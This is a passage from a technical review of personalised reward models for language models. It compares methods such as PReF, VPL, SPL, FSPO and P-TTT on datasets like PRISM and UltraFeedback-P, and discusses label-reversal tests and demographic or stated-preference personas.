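For unseen PRISM participants, responses chosen with PReF beat non-personalised ones 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten. Responses generated with the participant's own written instructions won 62% of the time. But GPT-4o simulated the preferences from profiles that included those instructions, so this comparison can't show what the participants would have chosen.

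The human test had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and technology. Each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights, using features trained on the simulated users of Attributes. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers chose the personalised revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

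This is encouraging because the features came entirely from simulation and still helped with real people. The study doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, though. GPT-4o had revised every personalised response to have two particular attributes, and some of these attributes may appeal to most people. Comparing each volunteer's revision with one selected for another volunteer would have tested this.

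### When a new user has made few choices

When the data provide little information about a user, the weights depend on the method's prior assumptions. PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero, so for a user who has answered no questions, it predicts a 50% chance of preferring either option in any pair. Reward Basis Decomposition pulls them towards the population average, so its predictions for a new user match those of a pooled model until the user's choices shift the weights.

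Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the shared weights w_0 from which each user's training starts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, divides each training user's pairs into two sets. It starts from w_0 and takes a few training steps on the first set to obtain personal weights. It then measures the loss of those weights on the second set and adjusts w_0 and the features to reduce it. This mimics adapting to a new user and favours a w_0 from which a few steps lead to good predictions.

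In the earlier example, suppose that w_0 is (1, 1), so A and B both score 1.1, and a new user picks B. One training step with a step size of 1 adds 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.6) to the weights, which become (0.7, 1.3). The same step from (0, 0) gives (−0.3, 0.3). Both sets of weights now favour warmth over conciseness. But when one response in a pair is 0.6 higher on both features, the first set predicts a 77% preference for it and the second only 50%. Starting from the learned weights preserves what most people like where the user's own choices provide no evidence.

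Averaging the loss over all users could still produce a starting point that suits the majority but is far from the weights of unusual users. Cai and colleagues therefore count users more heavily if their loss on the second set is high. They report that the whole method outperforms earlier ones, both with few examples and for hard-to-model users. But a user's loss can also be high because they choose carelessly, and no starting point would help to predict those choices.

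None of these methods records how uncertain a user's weights are when it makes a prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a probability distribution. Its method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), replaces logistic regression with a trained encoder. The encoder assigns each of the user's preference examples a position in a space of tastes and a variance that measures how uncertain that position is. VRF then averages the positions, weighting each by 1/variance so that more certain positions count more. If one example has position 1 and variance 1, and another has position 3 and variance 0.25, the average is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.6 and its variance is 1/5.

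Each reward feature has a distribution in the same space as the user's, and the closer the two distributions are, the larger the user's weight on that feature. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one. The encoder and the features' positions are learned from many users, so even one example can place a new user near a taste seen in training. Once the language model has processed the examples, computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit their weights by gradient descent.

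The variance is an incomplete measure of uncertainty because it falls with every additional example, even if the examples contradict each other. The formula doesn't include how far apart the examples' positions are. Lee and colleagues show a user with varied tastes whose uncertainty is higher than that of a more consistent user with the same number of examples. That difference can only come from the variances the encoder assigned to the individual examples.

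VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the features disagree. Suppose a user has weights of 0.5 on each of two features, and the first favours response A by 3 points while the second favours B by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A. The variance of the two gaps is 4, and VRF divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8), or about 1.6, which lowers the probability to 65%. If all the weight were on the first feature, VRF would make no correction.

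### Accuracy for unseen users

Lee and colleagues compared several of these models on the same data, using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows pairwise accuracy for unseen users. The TL;DR results are for the version with 150 training pairs per seen user.

| Model | PersonalLLM, very diverse users | PersonalLLM, similar users | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.5% | 94.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
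| Poddar and colleagues' encoder | 86.9% | 91.5% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 92.8% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 96.4% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

On PersonalLLM, only VRF beat the pooled model. The simulated users agreed so often that, even on the most diverse version, the pooled model was right on 90.5% of pairs. VRF gained about half of the remaining 9.5 points. On that version, PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for seen users, well above the pooled model's, but only 81.1% for unseen users. The comparison used pairs from the dataset, so PReF could not benefit from choosing its own questions.

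The differences are much smaller on the real choices in PRISM. VRF beat the pooled model by 1.4 points and PAL by 0.8, while the standard deviation between runs reached 0.9 points. LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model. The original LoRe paper reports higher accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues dispute them after a replication. VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had only one preference example.

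Much of VRF's advantage on PRISM seems to depend on its more cautious predictions. When Lee and colleagues trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead, its accuracy for unseen users fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model's. The correction also made the predicted probabilities more reliable. Across seen and unseen users, they differed from the actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. Lee and colleagues did not report this measure for PAL, LoRe or PReF, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty rather than from personalisation in general.

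## Past preference examples as input to the reward model

VRF's encoder turns a user's preference examples into a few weights on shared features. Other methods let the examples affect the score more freely, either by compressing them into a vector that the reward model takes as input or by placing them in the prompt as text. These methods need only a few earlier choices from a new user and no stored parameters for that user, but it is less certain that the reward model uses those choices properly.

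### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar and colleagues introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an influential encoder method, in 2024. A language model first converts each response in the user's examples, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network then combines the two vectors of each pair, with the chosen response first, so the order encodes the user's choice. An attention layer merges the results for all pairs into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the user embedding z. VPL draws z from the distribution these define, appends it to the vector of a new response and passes both through another small network, which outputs the score.

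Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z)) − β KL(q(z | examples) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second penalises, with weight β, the distance between the encoder's distribution q and a standard normal distribution, which keeps the encoder from memorising each user. For a single number in z, the distance is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is 0 if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 if μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Putting information about the user into z therefore improves the overall objective only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added penalty.

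Poddar and colleagues found that, on larger datasets, the encoder learned well only if they paired each training comparison with several sets of examples from the same user (they used four or eight). The examples came from a fixed pool of 100 questions in the GPT-2 experiments and 16 in the Llama 2 7B experiments. They compare the pool to a survey from which each new user answers two to eight questions.

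On UltraFeedback-P-2, VPL's accuracy was 74.8% with GPT-2 and 76.4% with Llama 2 7B, while pooled models were near 50%. On UltraFeedback-P-4, VPL's accuracy with GPT-2 was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the pooled model. Using a fixed set of questions makes the task easier, because the encoder can learn how each type of user answers each one. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would ideally learn from choices made in ordinary conversation.

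They also tested how much VPL depends on the examples' labels, which mark the chosen response in each pair. VPL still beat the pooled model when they reversed 25% of the labels at test time, but its advantage disappeared when they reversed 50%, which makes the labels random. Reversing labels would not have affected an encoder that relied only on the examples' topics, so VPL did use the labels in this test.

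Longer sets of examples made VPL more accurate even when many labels were wrong. If each correctly labelled example identifies the user's type and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the majority of three examples points to the right type 84% of the time, and the majority of seven 93% of the time.

VPL's scores also cause a problem when developers use them to train a language model. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the range of scores varied greatly with z, so users with a wide range could dominate training. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user prefers this response to others in the dataset, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved results in simulated robot tasks. In the same simulations, choosing the questions expected to reveal most about z halved the number a user had to answer.

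### When the reward model ignores the embedding

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce VPL's gains. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, VPL's encoder did worse than the pooled model for unseen users on every dataset. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces the problem to posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same distribution for everyone and the reward model ignores z. Kim and Kim confirmed this by replacing z with random noise, which hardly changed the predictions.

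Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model can also predict many choices from the full prompt and response, without z. Once it ignores z, changes to the encoder no longer affect the predictions, so only the penalty still acts on the encoder. Training then pulls μ towards 0 and σ towards 1, where the penalty vanishes.

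A smaller penalty didn't solve the problem. On UltraFeedback-P-4, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights that Kim and Kim tried, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. On UltraFeedback-P-2, about 90% of the numbers in z still varied between sets of examples at the middle weight, but accuracy was no higher than the pooled model's. An embedding can therefore vary between users without containing anything useful about their taste.

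Kim and Kim tested what a working encoder does on the toy dataset Pets by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's examples, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite taste. With Llama 3.2 3B, where VPL worked, the swap reversed the sign of μ and left the variance unchanged. This makes sense because opposite choices reverse the direction of a taste but provide the same amount of evidence. With Llama 3.1 8B, where VPL collapsed, the swap changed neither μ nor the variance.

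Their repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this symmetry into training with an additional loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η is a constant, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first term is 0 if the swap exactly reverses μ and 1 if it has no effect.

SPL also transforms z through a series of shifts and scalings, so that the distribution of z can take more complex shapes than a bell curve. The encoder's extra output c controls these steps. SPL splits c into a part that changes sign under a swap, ½(c − c_swap), and a part that stays the same, ½(c + c_swap). If c = (3, 1) and c_swap = (−1, 1), the parts are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The part that changes sign controls the shifts, and the other controls the scaling. A final component adjusts how strongly z influences each score.

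| Model | Pets, 3B | Pets, 8B | UltraFeedback-P-2, 3B | UltraFeedback-P-2, 8B | UltraFeedback-P-4, 3B | UltraFeedback-P-4, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 57.5% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 99.7% | 75.3% | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 100% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

SPL gained almost 5 points over the pooled model on UltraFeedback-P-4 but only 1 on UltraFeedback-P-2. The pooled model's accuracy of 62% on UltraFeedback-P-2 suggests that Kim and Kim, unlike Poddar and colleagues, kept pairs on which the two users agree.

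A simpler way to represent which response the user preferred is to subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's and encode the difference. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes this input for a version of VPL. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the encoder's whole input, although training could still lead the reward model to ignore the encoder's output.

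### Group Preference Optimization

A model can compare a new response with each of the examples instead of compressing them into one vector. In *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a separate transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this. A language model first converts each prompt-response pair into a vector x. GPO then joins x to the score y that the response received, forming one input token. When GPO has to predict a response's score, it puts 0 in place of y. It leaves out information about position, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

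In each training step, GPO picks a group, which can be a single person, and randomly splits the group's scored responses into examples and targets. It then learns to predict the targets' scores from the examples. Repeating this for many groups trains the model to infer a new group's preferences from a few examples, which is a form of meta-learning.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on two datasets of survey answers from real people. The first had 500 multiple-choice questions and 22 demographic groups in the United States, and the second had 2,554 questions and 14 countries. Each answer's score was the share of the group that picked it. Given 15 or 20 examples, GPO matched the distribution of answers from groups absent from training 7.1% better than the next-best method on the first dataset and 8.4% better on the second.

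The experiment on individuals used a sample of 100 participants from each of 15 surveys. GPO received a person's answers to 12 questions and predicted their answers to 18 others on the same topic. It was trained on 40% of the participants and predicted the answers of the remaining 60% more accurately than the other methods did.

Testing on so many real people is useful, but survey answers are easier to transfer between people than preferences on open-ended prompts. Everyone answered the same questions, so GPO could learn which answers tend to go together. A chatbot's reward model has to predict preferences between long responses that nobody has judged before.

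Zhao and colleagues also tried putting the examples into the prompt of an ordinary language model. Without further training, the model's predictions were worse with the examples than without them. They suspect the format was too unlike the model's training text. Fine-tuning the model on such prompts worked much better and came second to GPO on the US survey, but training took 4.7 times as long.

### Examples in the prompt

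A reward model with the user's past examples in its prompt needs no separate encoder. Its input lists the user's earlier prompts and responses, with each response labelled as chosen or rejected, followed by the new prompt and the response to score. The model can compare the new response with the full text of every example, so no detail is lost to compression.

Including past preference examples makes the prompt longer for every prediction. Four pairs of 300-token responses add 2,400 tokens, not counting the earlier prompts. The attention mechanism relates every token to all earlier ones, so doubling the input length quadruples the attention computation.

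Retrieval keeps the input short by including only the most relevant examples, as in the method tested by Dong and colleagues. It can also capture tastes that vary by topic, because the model receives the user's medical examples when the prompt is a medical question. But a user who asks about something new has no such examples, and the closest ones may share a subject with the new prompt but reveal little about the user's taste.

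Ordinary language models can use preference examples in a prompt poorly if the preferences are unusual, as in Barreto and colleagues' test. Developers therefore train the model on prompts that contain examples from many users.

### Few-shot preference optimisation

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, treat each user as a separate task in meta-learning. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) puts N of a user's preference pairs into the prompt of a language model and trains it to prefer the response that the same user chose in another pair. As in P-RLHF, the score is implicit in the language model's probabilities. For most of the experiments, Singh and colleagues used this loss:

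(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected))

All probabilities are conditional on the prompt. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when h = 5. The loss therefore doesn't push the score gap towards infinity for a perfectly consistent user, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss does.

Singh and colleagues describe the labels as an N-bit representation of the user, since N yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2^N types of user. Four examples can separate up to 16 types and eight up to 256, but fewer if the questions are similar or uninformative.

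They generated more than a million preferences of simulated users, because collecting as many from people would be expensive. Meta-learning needs many different tasks, but each task must be consistent enough for its examples to help predict new choices. Otherwise the model may learn shortcuts that work only on the training data. In an early version of the data, the same user might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and steakhouses in another, because the user's description didn't mention diet.

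A language model therefore added details to each description until the description determined the user's choices. This reduced the entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, which is equivalent to picking the same response 97% of the time instead of 66%. Singh and colleagues also removed choices that changed when they swapped the order of the two responses. They regenerated the data if users disagreed too much, so that a model trained on it could transfer what it learned from one user to another.

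The largest test had 1,500 simulated users with different ages, genders and locations. A language model judged which response suited each user better. The table shows how often each method beat the original Llama 3.2 3B, which had no information about the user.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with examples in the prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training without examples | 72.4% |
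| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

More than two thirds of FSPO's gain over 50% came from preference training that didn't distinguish between users. Past preference examples added 10 points. Having the model write a description of the user before answering added another 8, which brought it close to the result with the true description. Training this version requires true descriptions, which simulated users have by design.

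Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who first made choices to serve as examples and then compared responses to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68% of the time, and to that of a model trained on the dataset's responses without preferences 72% of the time. These results show that a model trained only on simulated users can produce responses that real people prefer. How much the examples contributed is unclear, because the study didn't include the model that had preference training but no examples, which was the strongest non-personalised model in the simulation.

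### Reversing the labels

A reward model can benefit from examples in its prompt without learning what the user likes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* showed this in September 2026 by training two reward models, based on Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with four examples per prediction, and then swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the examples. The text of the responses stayed the same.

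Randomly swapped labels could match no simulated user or leave the preference on the target pair unclear. The researchers kept a swap only if the new labels matched at least one simulated user and every matching user preferred the opposite target response. They counted only targets that the model had predicted correctly before the swap. A model that had learned the users' preferences would reverse its prediction nearly every time, while one that ignored the labels would almost never do so.

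The models reversed only 14.05% of these predictions on average across UltraFeedback-P-2, UltraFeedback-P-4 and PersonalLLM, even though the examples now showed the opposite preferences.

On UltraFeedback-P-2, adding examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for Qwen and from 50% to almost 100% for Llama, so the models were using the examples. But accuracy on the test data was only 53% for Qwen and 52% for Llama, so what the models learned from the examples did not generalise to new choices.

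*Using Context Is Not Enough* suggests that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising the questions in the examples. The design of the dataset makes this plausible. The two users in UltraFeedback-P-2 disagree on every pair, so a model without examples can't do much better than 50%. The researchers drew four examples for each target from a pool of 100 pairs. This allows about 3.9 million combinations, so nearly all of the 7,516 training targets have a unique one. A model could memorise which answer goes with each combination without comparing chosen and rejected responses, but this wouldn't help it on new targets.

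If this explanation is right, pairing each training comparison with several sets of examples, as Poddar and colleagues did, should make memorising harder. The explanation would also show why high training accuracy is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to personalise.

The low reversal rate and the low test accuracy are related. When a model is right 53% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, many of its correct predictions are lucky guesses, so there is little reason to expect them to depend on the labels. The task should also have been easy, because a single labelled example in UltraFeedback-P-2 is enough to identify which of the two users made the choices.

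The researchers added a paragraph to the prompt that explained the labels and asked the model to reward similarity to the chosen responses, but this didn't solve the problem. For Qwen on UltraFeedback-P-2, the share of reversed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0%, and test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0%. On UltraFeedback-P-4, reversals fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 60.5% to 58.8%.

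### Do larger models use the labels?

Both models in this test were tiny by 2026 standards, and all users were simulated. Larger models may connect labels to responses more reliably, but the evidence for this is indirect.

FSPO's results suggest that a model with 3 billion parameters can use the labels. In one task, some users want positive reviews of films and books, some want negative ones, and others differ in the length they prefer. Singh and colleagues generated the candidate reviews for randomly selected personas, so the text of the examples should reveal little about which user judged them. With eight examples, FSPO still beat the original model 80% of the time for users seen in training, so it probably relied on the labels, although the researchers didn't reverse them to check.

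*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised language-model agents, tested whether the history has to come from the user whose choices are being predicted. In 500 sessions, three models chose among candidate items with the user's own history, another user's history of the same length, or no history. The user's own history helped substantially, while another user's gave results close to those with no history, so the models must have used information specific to the user. However, the two users' histories differed in topics as well as choices, so the models could have relied on the topics alone.

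A larger model didn't help in Kim and Kim's swap test, where the encoder based on Llama 3.2 3B responded to reversed labels and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B did not. Their test used compressed embeddings rather than examples in a prompt, so it can't show whether size helps with prompted examples either. Reversing the labels in the prompt of a larger reward model would test this directly.

### Writing the examples into the weights

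*Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which uses the user's examples to change the reward model's weights instead of adding them to the prompt. P-TTT needs no permanent parameters for each user because it can compute the changes from the examples whenever the model makes a prediction.

P-TTT changes one weight matrix W in every sixth layer of the network. This matrix takes a vector k, which represents the response up to its last token, and turns it into the layer's output Wk. For each example, with k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one, P-TTT makes the update

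W ← W + η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

η is the step size. The reward model uses a set of weights to turn its final representation into a score, and the vector v is a learned transformation of those weights, so it represents a direction associated with high scores. The update moves the output along v for responses like the chosen one and in the opposite direction for responses like the rejected one.

Suppose that k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1), v has length 1 and η = 0.5. The difference k⁺ − k⁻ is (1, −1). For a new response with k = (0.8, 0.2), the update changes the output along v by

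0.5 × (1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2) = +0.3

The new response resembles the chosen one, so its score rises. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels turns the difference into (−1, 1) and the change in score into −0.3. The labels determine the sign of the update here, whereas a model that receives them in a prompt has to learn what they mean.

Examples reverse a prediction only if they change the score gap between two responses by more than the gap the model would have predicted without them. Suppose that a second response has k = (0.2, 0.8), so its output changes by −0.3, and that these changes pass directly into the scores. The examples then widen the gap between the two responses by 0.6 with the original labels and narrow it by 0.6 with reversed ones. An initial gap of 0.4 becomes 1.0 with the original labels and −0.2 with reversed ones, so the prediction flips. An initial gap of 0.8 becomes 1.4 or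 0.2, so the prediction stays the same.

In the label-reversal test, P-TTT reversed 77.81% of its initially correct predictions, compared with 14.05% for a model given the examples in its prompt. The researchers prove that reversing all labels exactly reverses the change in the score gap, but only for a network with a single layer of this kind. In a full model, later layers can alter the effect.

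The table compares P-TTT's test accuracy with that of other methods. PLUS turns the examples into a text summary, and Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai and colleagues, adapts a few user weights from a learned starting point.

| Model | UltraFeedback-P-2, Qwen | UltraFeedback-P-2, Llama | UltraFeedback-P-4, Qwen | UltraFeedback-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
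| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 49.9% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 51.9% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 51.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 56.6% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 50.6% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 70.7% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
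| P-TTT | 75.4% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

P-TTT beat the best alternative by 3.9 points on average. That alternative was Meta Reward Modeling in five of the six columns. Both methods update weights using the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the labels set the direction of the update.

GPO joins each response to its score and SPL trains its encoder to respond to swapped labels, but clearly labelled inputs were not enough to raise either method's score far above the pooled model's on UltraFeedback-P-2. The encoders' low scores may partly reflect the particular setup used in this comparison. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8% for VPL on the same dataset with GPT-2, almost the same as P-TTT's result, and it is unclear why VPL scored lower in this setup.

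P-TTT's accuracy also depends on the objective and timing of its weight updates. Replacing its objective with one designed for predicting the next token reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback-P-2 with Qwen from 75.4% to 50.1%. Updating and applying the weights at every token, instead of only at the end of each response, reduced it to 59.5%.

P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the model with examples in its prompt, because it doesn't need them there. Also including the examples in P-TTT's prompt changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the updated weights seem to contain most of what the model could use from them.

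The tests provide little evidence about new users. UltraFeedback-P-2 and UltraFeedback-P-4 use the same types of user for training and testing, and the PersonalLLM results combine 100 seen users with 20 unseen ones. The simulated users also follow their rules without error, and every prediction used four examples. Within one layer, P-TTT adds up the updates, so 40 similar examples would change the weights about ten times as much as four. Logistic regression avoids this because an example that the model already predicts well has little further effect. P-TTT might therefore need a smaller step size for users with long histories.

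## Personas from demographics and stated preferences

A stated persona is the only representation available before a new user has given any feedback, because identifiers, user weights and preference examples all depend on choices the user has already made. The persona can contain demographics, such as age, country or religion, and stated preferences, which are the user's own account of what they want from an assistant.

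PRISM's participants gave their demographics and stated preferences in a survey before they talked to any model. *Drift* (2025) reproduces the record of one participant, a divorced Christian woman aged 45 to 54 in the United States who works full-time and uses language models every day. Participants also described their values, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity from 0 to 100.

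Some stated preferences distinguish people better than others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports an average importance of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, but only 54 for reflecting the user's values. Almost everyone wants helpful and factual answers, so mentioning this in a persona adds little. Ratings for values and safety varied the most.

Stated preferences seem fairly stable. When *PRISM-X* showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Participants were also more comfortable with a system that used their stated preferences or ratings than one that used their demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

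### From a profile to a score

The developer puts the persona in the reward model's prompt, before the question and the response. A language model can judge responses this way without further training, using what it already associates with the description. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model on preference pairs, each accompanied by a persona, so that it learns from people's choices how the persona should change the score.

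The persona is the same for both responses in a pair, so it matters only if it changes their scores by different amounts. Suppose the score has three parts:

r(x, y | z) = q(x, y) + b(z) + m(x, y, z)

Here q is the response's general quality, b is a bonus that depends only on the persona z, and m measures how well the response suits that persona. The bonus b(z) cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Learning that older people give higher ratings therefore doesn't help a model predict which of two responses they will choose, whereas learning that they prefer formal answers would. This matters because much of the evidence on demographics comes from ratings of single texts.

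### Seen and unseen annotators

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) tested whether a language model can learn how demographics relate to people's judgements. It combined five datasets in which annotators in the United States rated texts and reported their gender, age, race and education. Annotators chose between "yes", "unsure" and "no" for safety and used a five-point scale for everything else.

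| What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Held out as unseen test annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 102 |
| Safety of conversations with an AI | 350 | 123 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 297 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use, and trained it to predict each annotator's rating. The input was the text alone, or the text preceded by the annotator's four attributes, an ID number, or both. A typical list of attributes was "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times and measured performance with macro-averaged F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

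One split of the data tested the model on new texts rated by annotators from the training data. The other tested it on annotators absent from the training data, although the texts could have appeared there.

| Added to the text | Seen annotators | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small gain on every task | Negligible gain |
| ID | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Attributes and ID | About the same as ID alone | Negligible gain |

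Attributes could have helped with unseen annotators, which an ID can't do. If the model had learned how older people judge politeness, it could have applied this to an older annotator it hadn't seen. The safety test had only 25 unseen annotators, but the result was the same in the sentiment test, which had 297.

For annotators in the training data, attributes and IDs helped most on texts that annotators disagreed about. Part of the gain from IDs may come from annotators' habits in using the rating scale, such as avoiding its extremes. These habits would matter less for preference pairs. On PRISM, Chen and colleagues similarly found that weights fitted to a participant's other conversations improved predictions of the participant's ratings but not of which response the participant rated higher.

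### Attributes as hidden identifiers

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a rare combination of attributes works as an identifier, which would explain why attributes help with seen annotators but not with unseen ones. In the invented example below, the model without profiles predicts the average rating of the four training annotators for everyone, while with profiles it predicts the average rating of the training annotators who share a person's profile.

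| Annotator | Profile | Usual rating | Prediction without profile | Prediction with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White woman, 50–59, college degree | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | White woman, 50–59, college degree | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | White woman, 50–59, college degree | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| D | Asian man, 40–44, graduate degree | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| E (unseen) | Asian man, 40–44, graduate degree | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

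A, B and C share a profile, so the model can't tell them apart. Nobody else in training has D's profile, so the model learns D's personal habit and predicts it perfectly. It then applies this habit to E, and its error doubles from 1.5 to 3. Both profiles occur in the real offensiveness data, where 17 of the 262 annotators have the profile shared by A, B and C, and only one has D's.

The researchers tested this explanation by comparing seen annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common profiles. Adding attributes helped most for unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for common ones. The explanation also fits the finding that attributes add nothing once the model has the ID.

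The researchers also raise a different explanation, that people with rare profiles have unusual experiences that affect their judgement more strongly. The test on unseen annotators can't rule this out, because a model can learn little about what a rare profile means from a single person. Researchers could test it by recruiting several people with the same rare profile and leaving some of them out of the training data.

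Earlier results on demographics conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding IDs made them less accurate than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues leave open whether the datasets or the model designs explain the difference.

### Do stated preferences work better?

*Beyond Demographics* did not include stated preferences, which should be more relevant to a reward model than demographics. A statement such as "I want short answers" is more directly related to a choice between two responses than the user's age is. Two studies from 2026 tested both kinds of information on PRISM.

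In *P-GenRM*, a paper about a reward model that writes its own description of the user, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested how well a prompted judge performed with different information. They ran OpenAI's o3 five times on a 15% sample of the dataset and averaged the results. Chen and colleagues instead trained a linear model on measurable features of responses, such as length and the use of refusal phrases. They added information about the participants and tested the model on people who weren't in its training data. The table shows the change in pairwise accuracy, in percentage points.

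| Added information | o3 as judge (62.4% without it) | Linear model (65.8% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | +0.9 | −0.6, with experience of language models included |
| Description of own values | +0.8 | Not reported |
| Importance ratings | +1.2 | −0.2 or 0.0, depending on how the model used them |
| Description of desired AI behaviour | +1.8 | +0.1 |

In both studies, participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave were the most useful stated information, but the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for this experiment, but the standard error in their other tests on PRISM was usually between 0.5 and 1 point, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. In the linear model, the gain of 0.1 points was within the margin of error, while demographics made predictions reliably worse. A simple linear model can't interpret a written description as well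 as o3 can, which may explain why o3 gained more.

Training on other people's choices improved accuracy much more than demographics did. On a harder selection of PRISM pairs, demographics raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge from 52.0% to 53.0%, and of the 70B version from 54.0% to 54.2%. A reward model based on the 8B version and trained on people's pooled choices reached 63.3%. Chen and colleagues also gained 1.1 points by replacing their linear model with a more flexible pooled one.

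Personas can also fail when developers use them to generate responses. In *PRISM-X*, participants picked the first response from a model with a persona in its prompt in 17.7% of trials, and the first response from a generic model in 22.0%. The personas contained demographics, and some also summarised the person's stated preferences and past choices. Much of the difference arose because the models with personas wrote shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence that the personas were wrong.

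### Preferences that people don't state

People may not know which qualities they reward in a response, or may not think to mention them. *Drift* warns that a participant's profile may not match the preferences they follow when they judge responses. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points out of 100.

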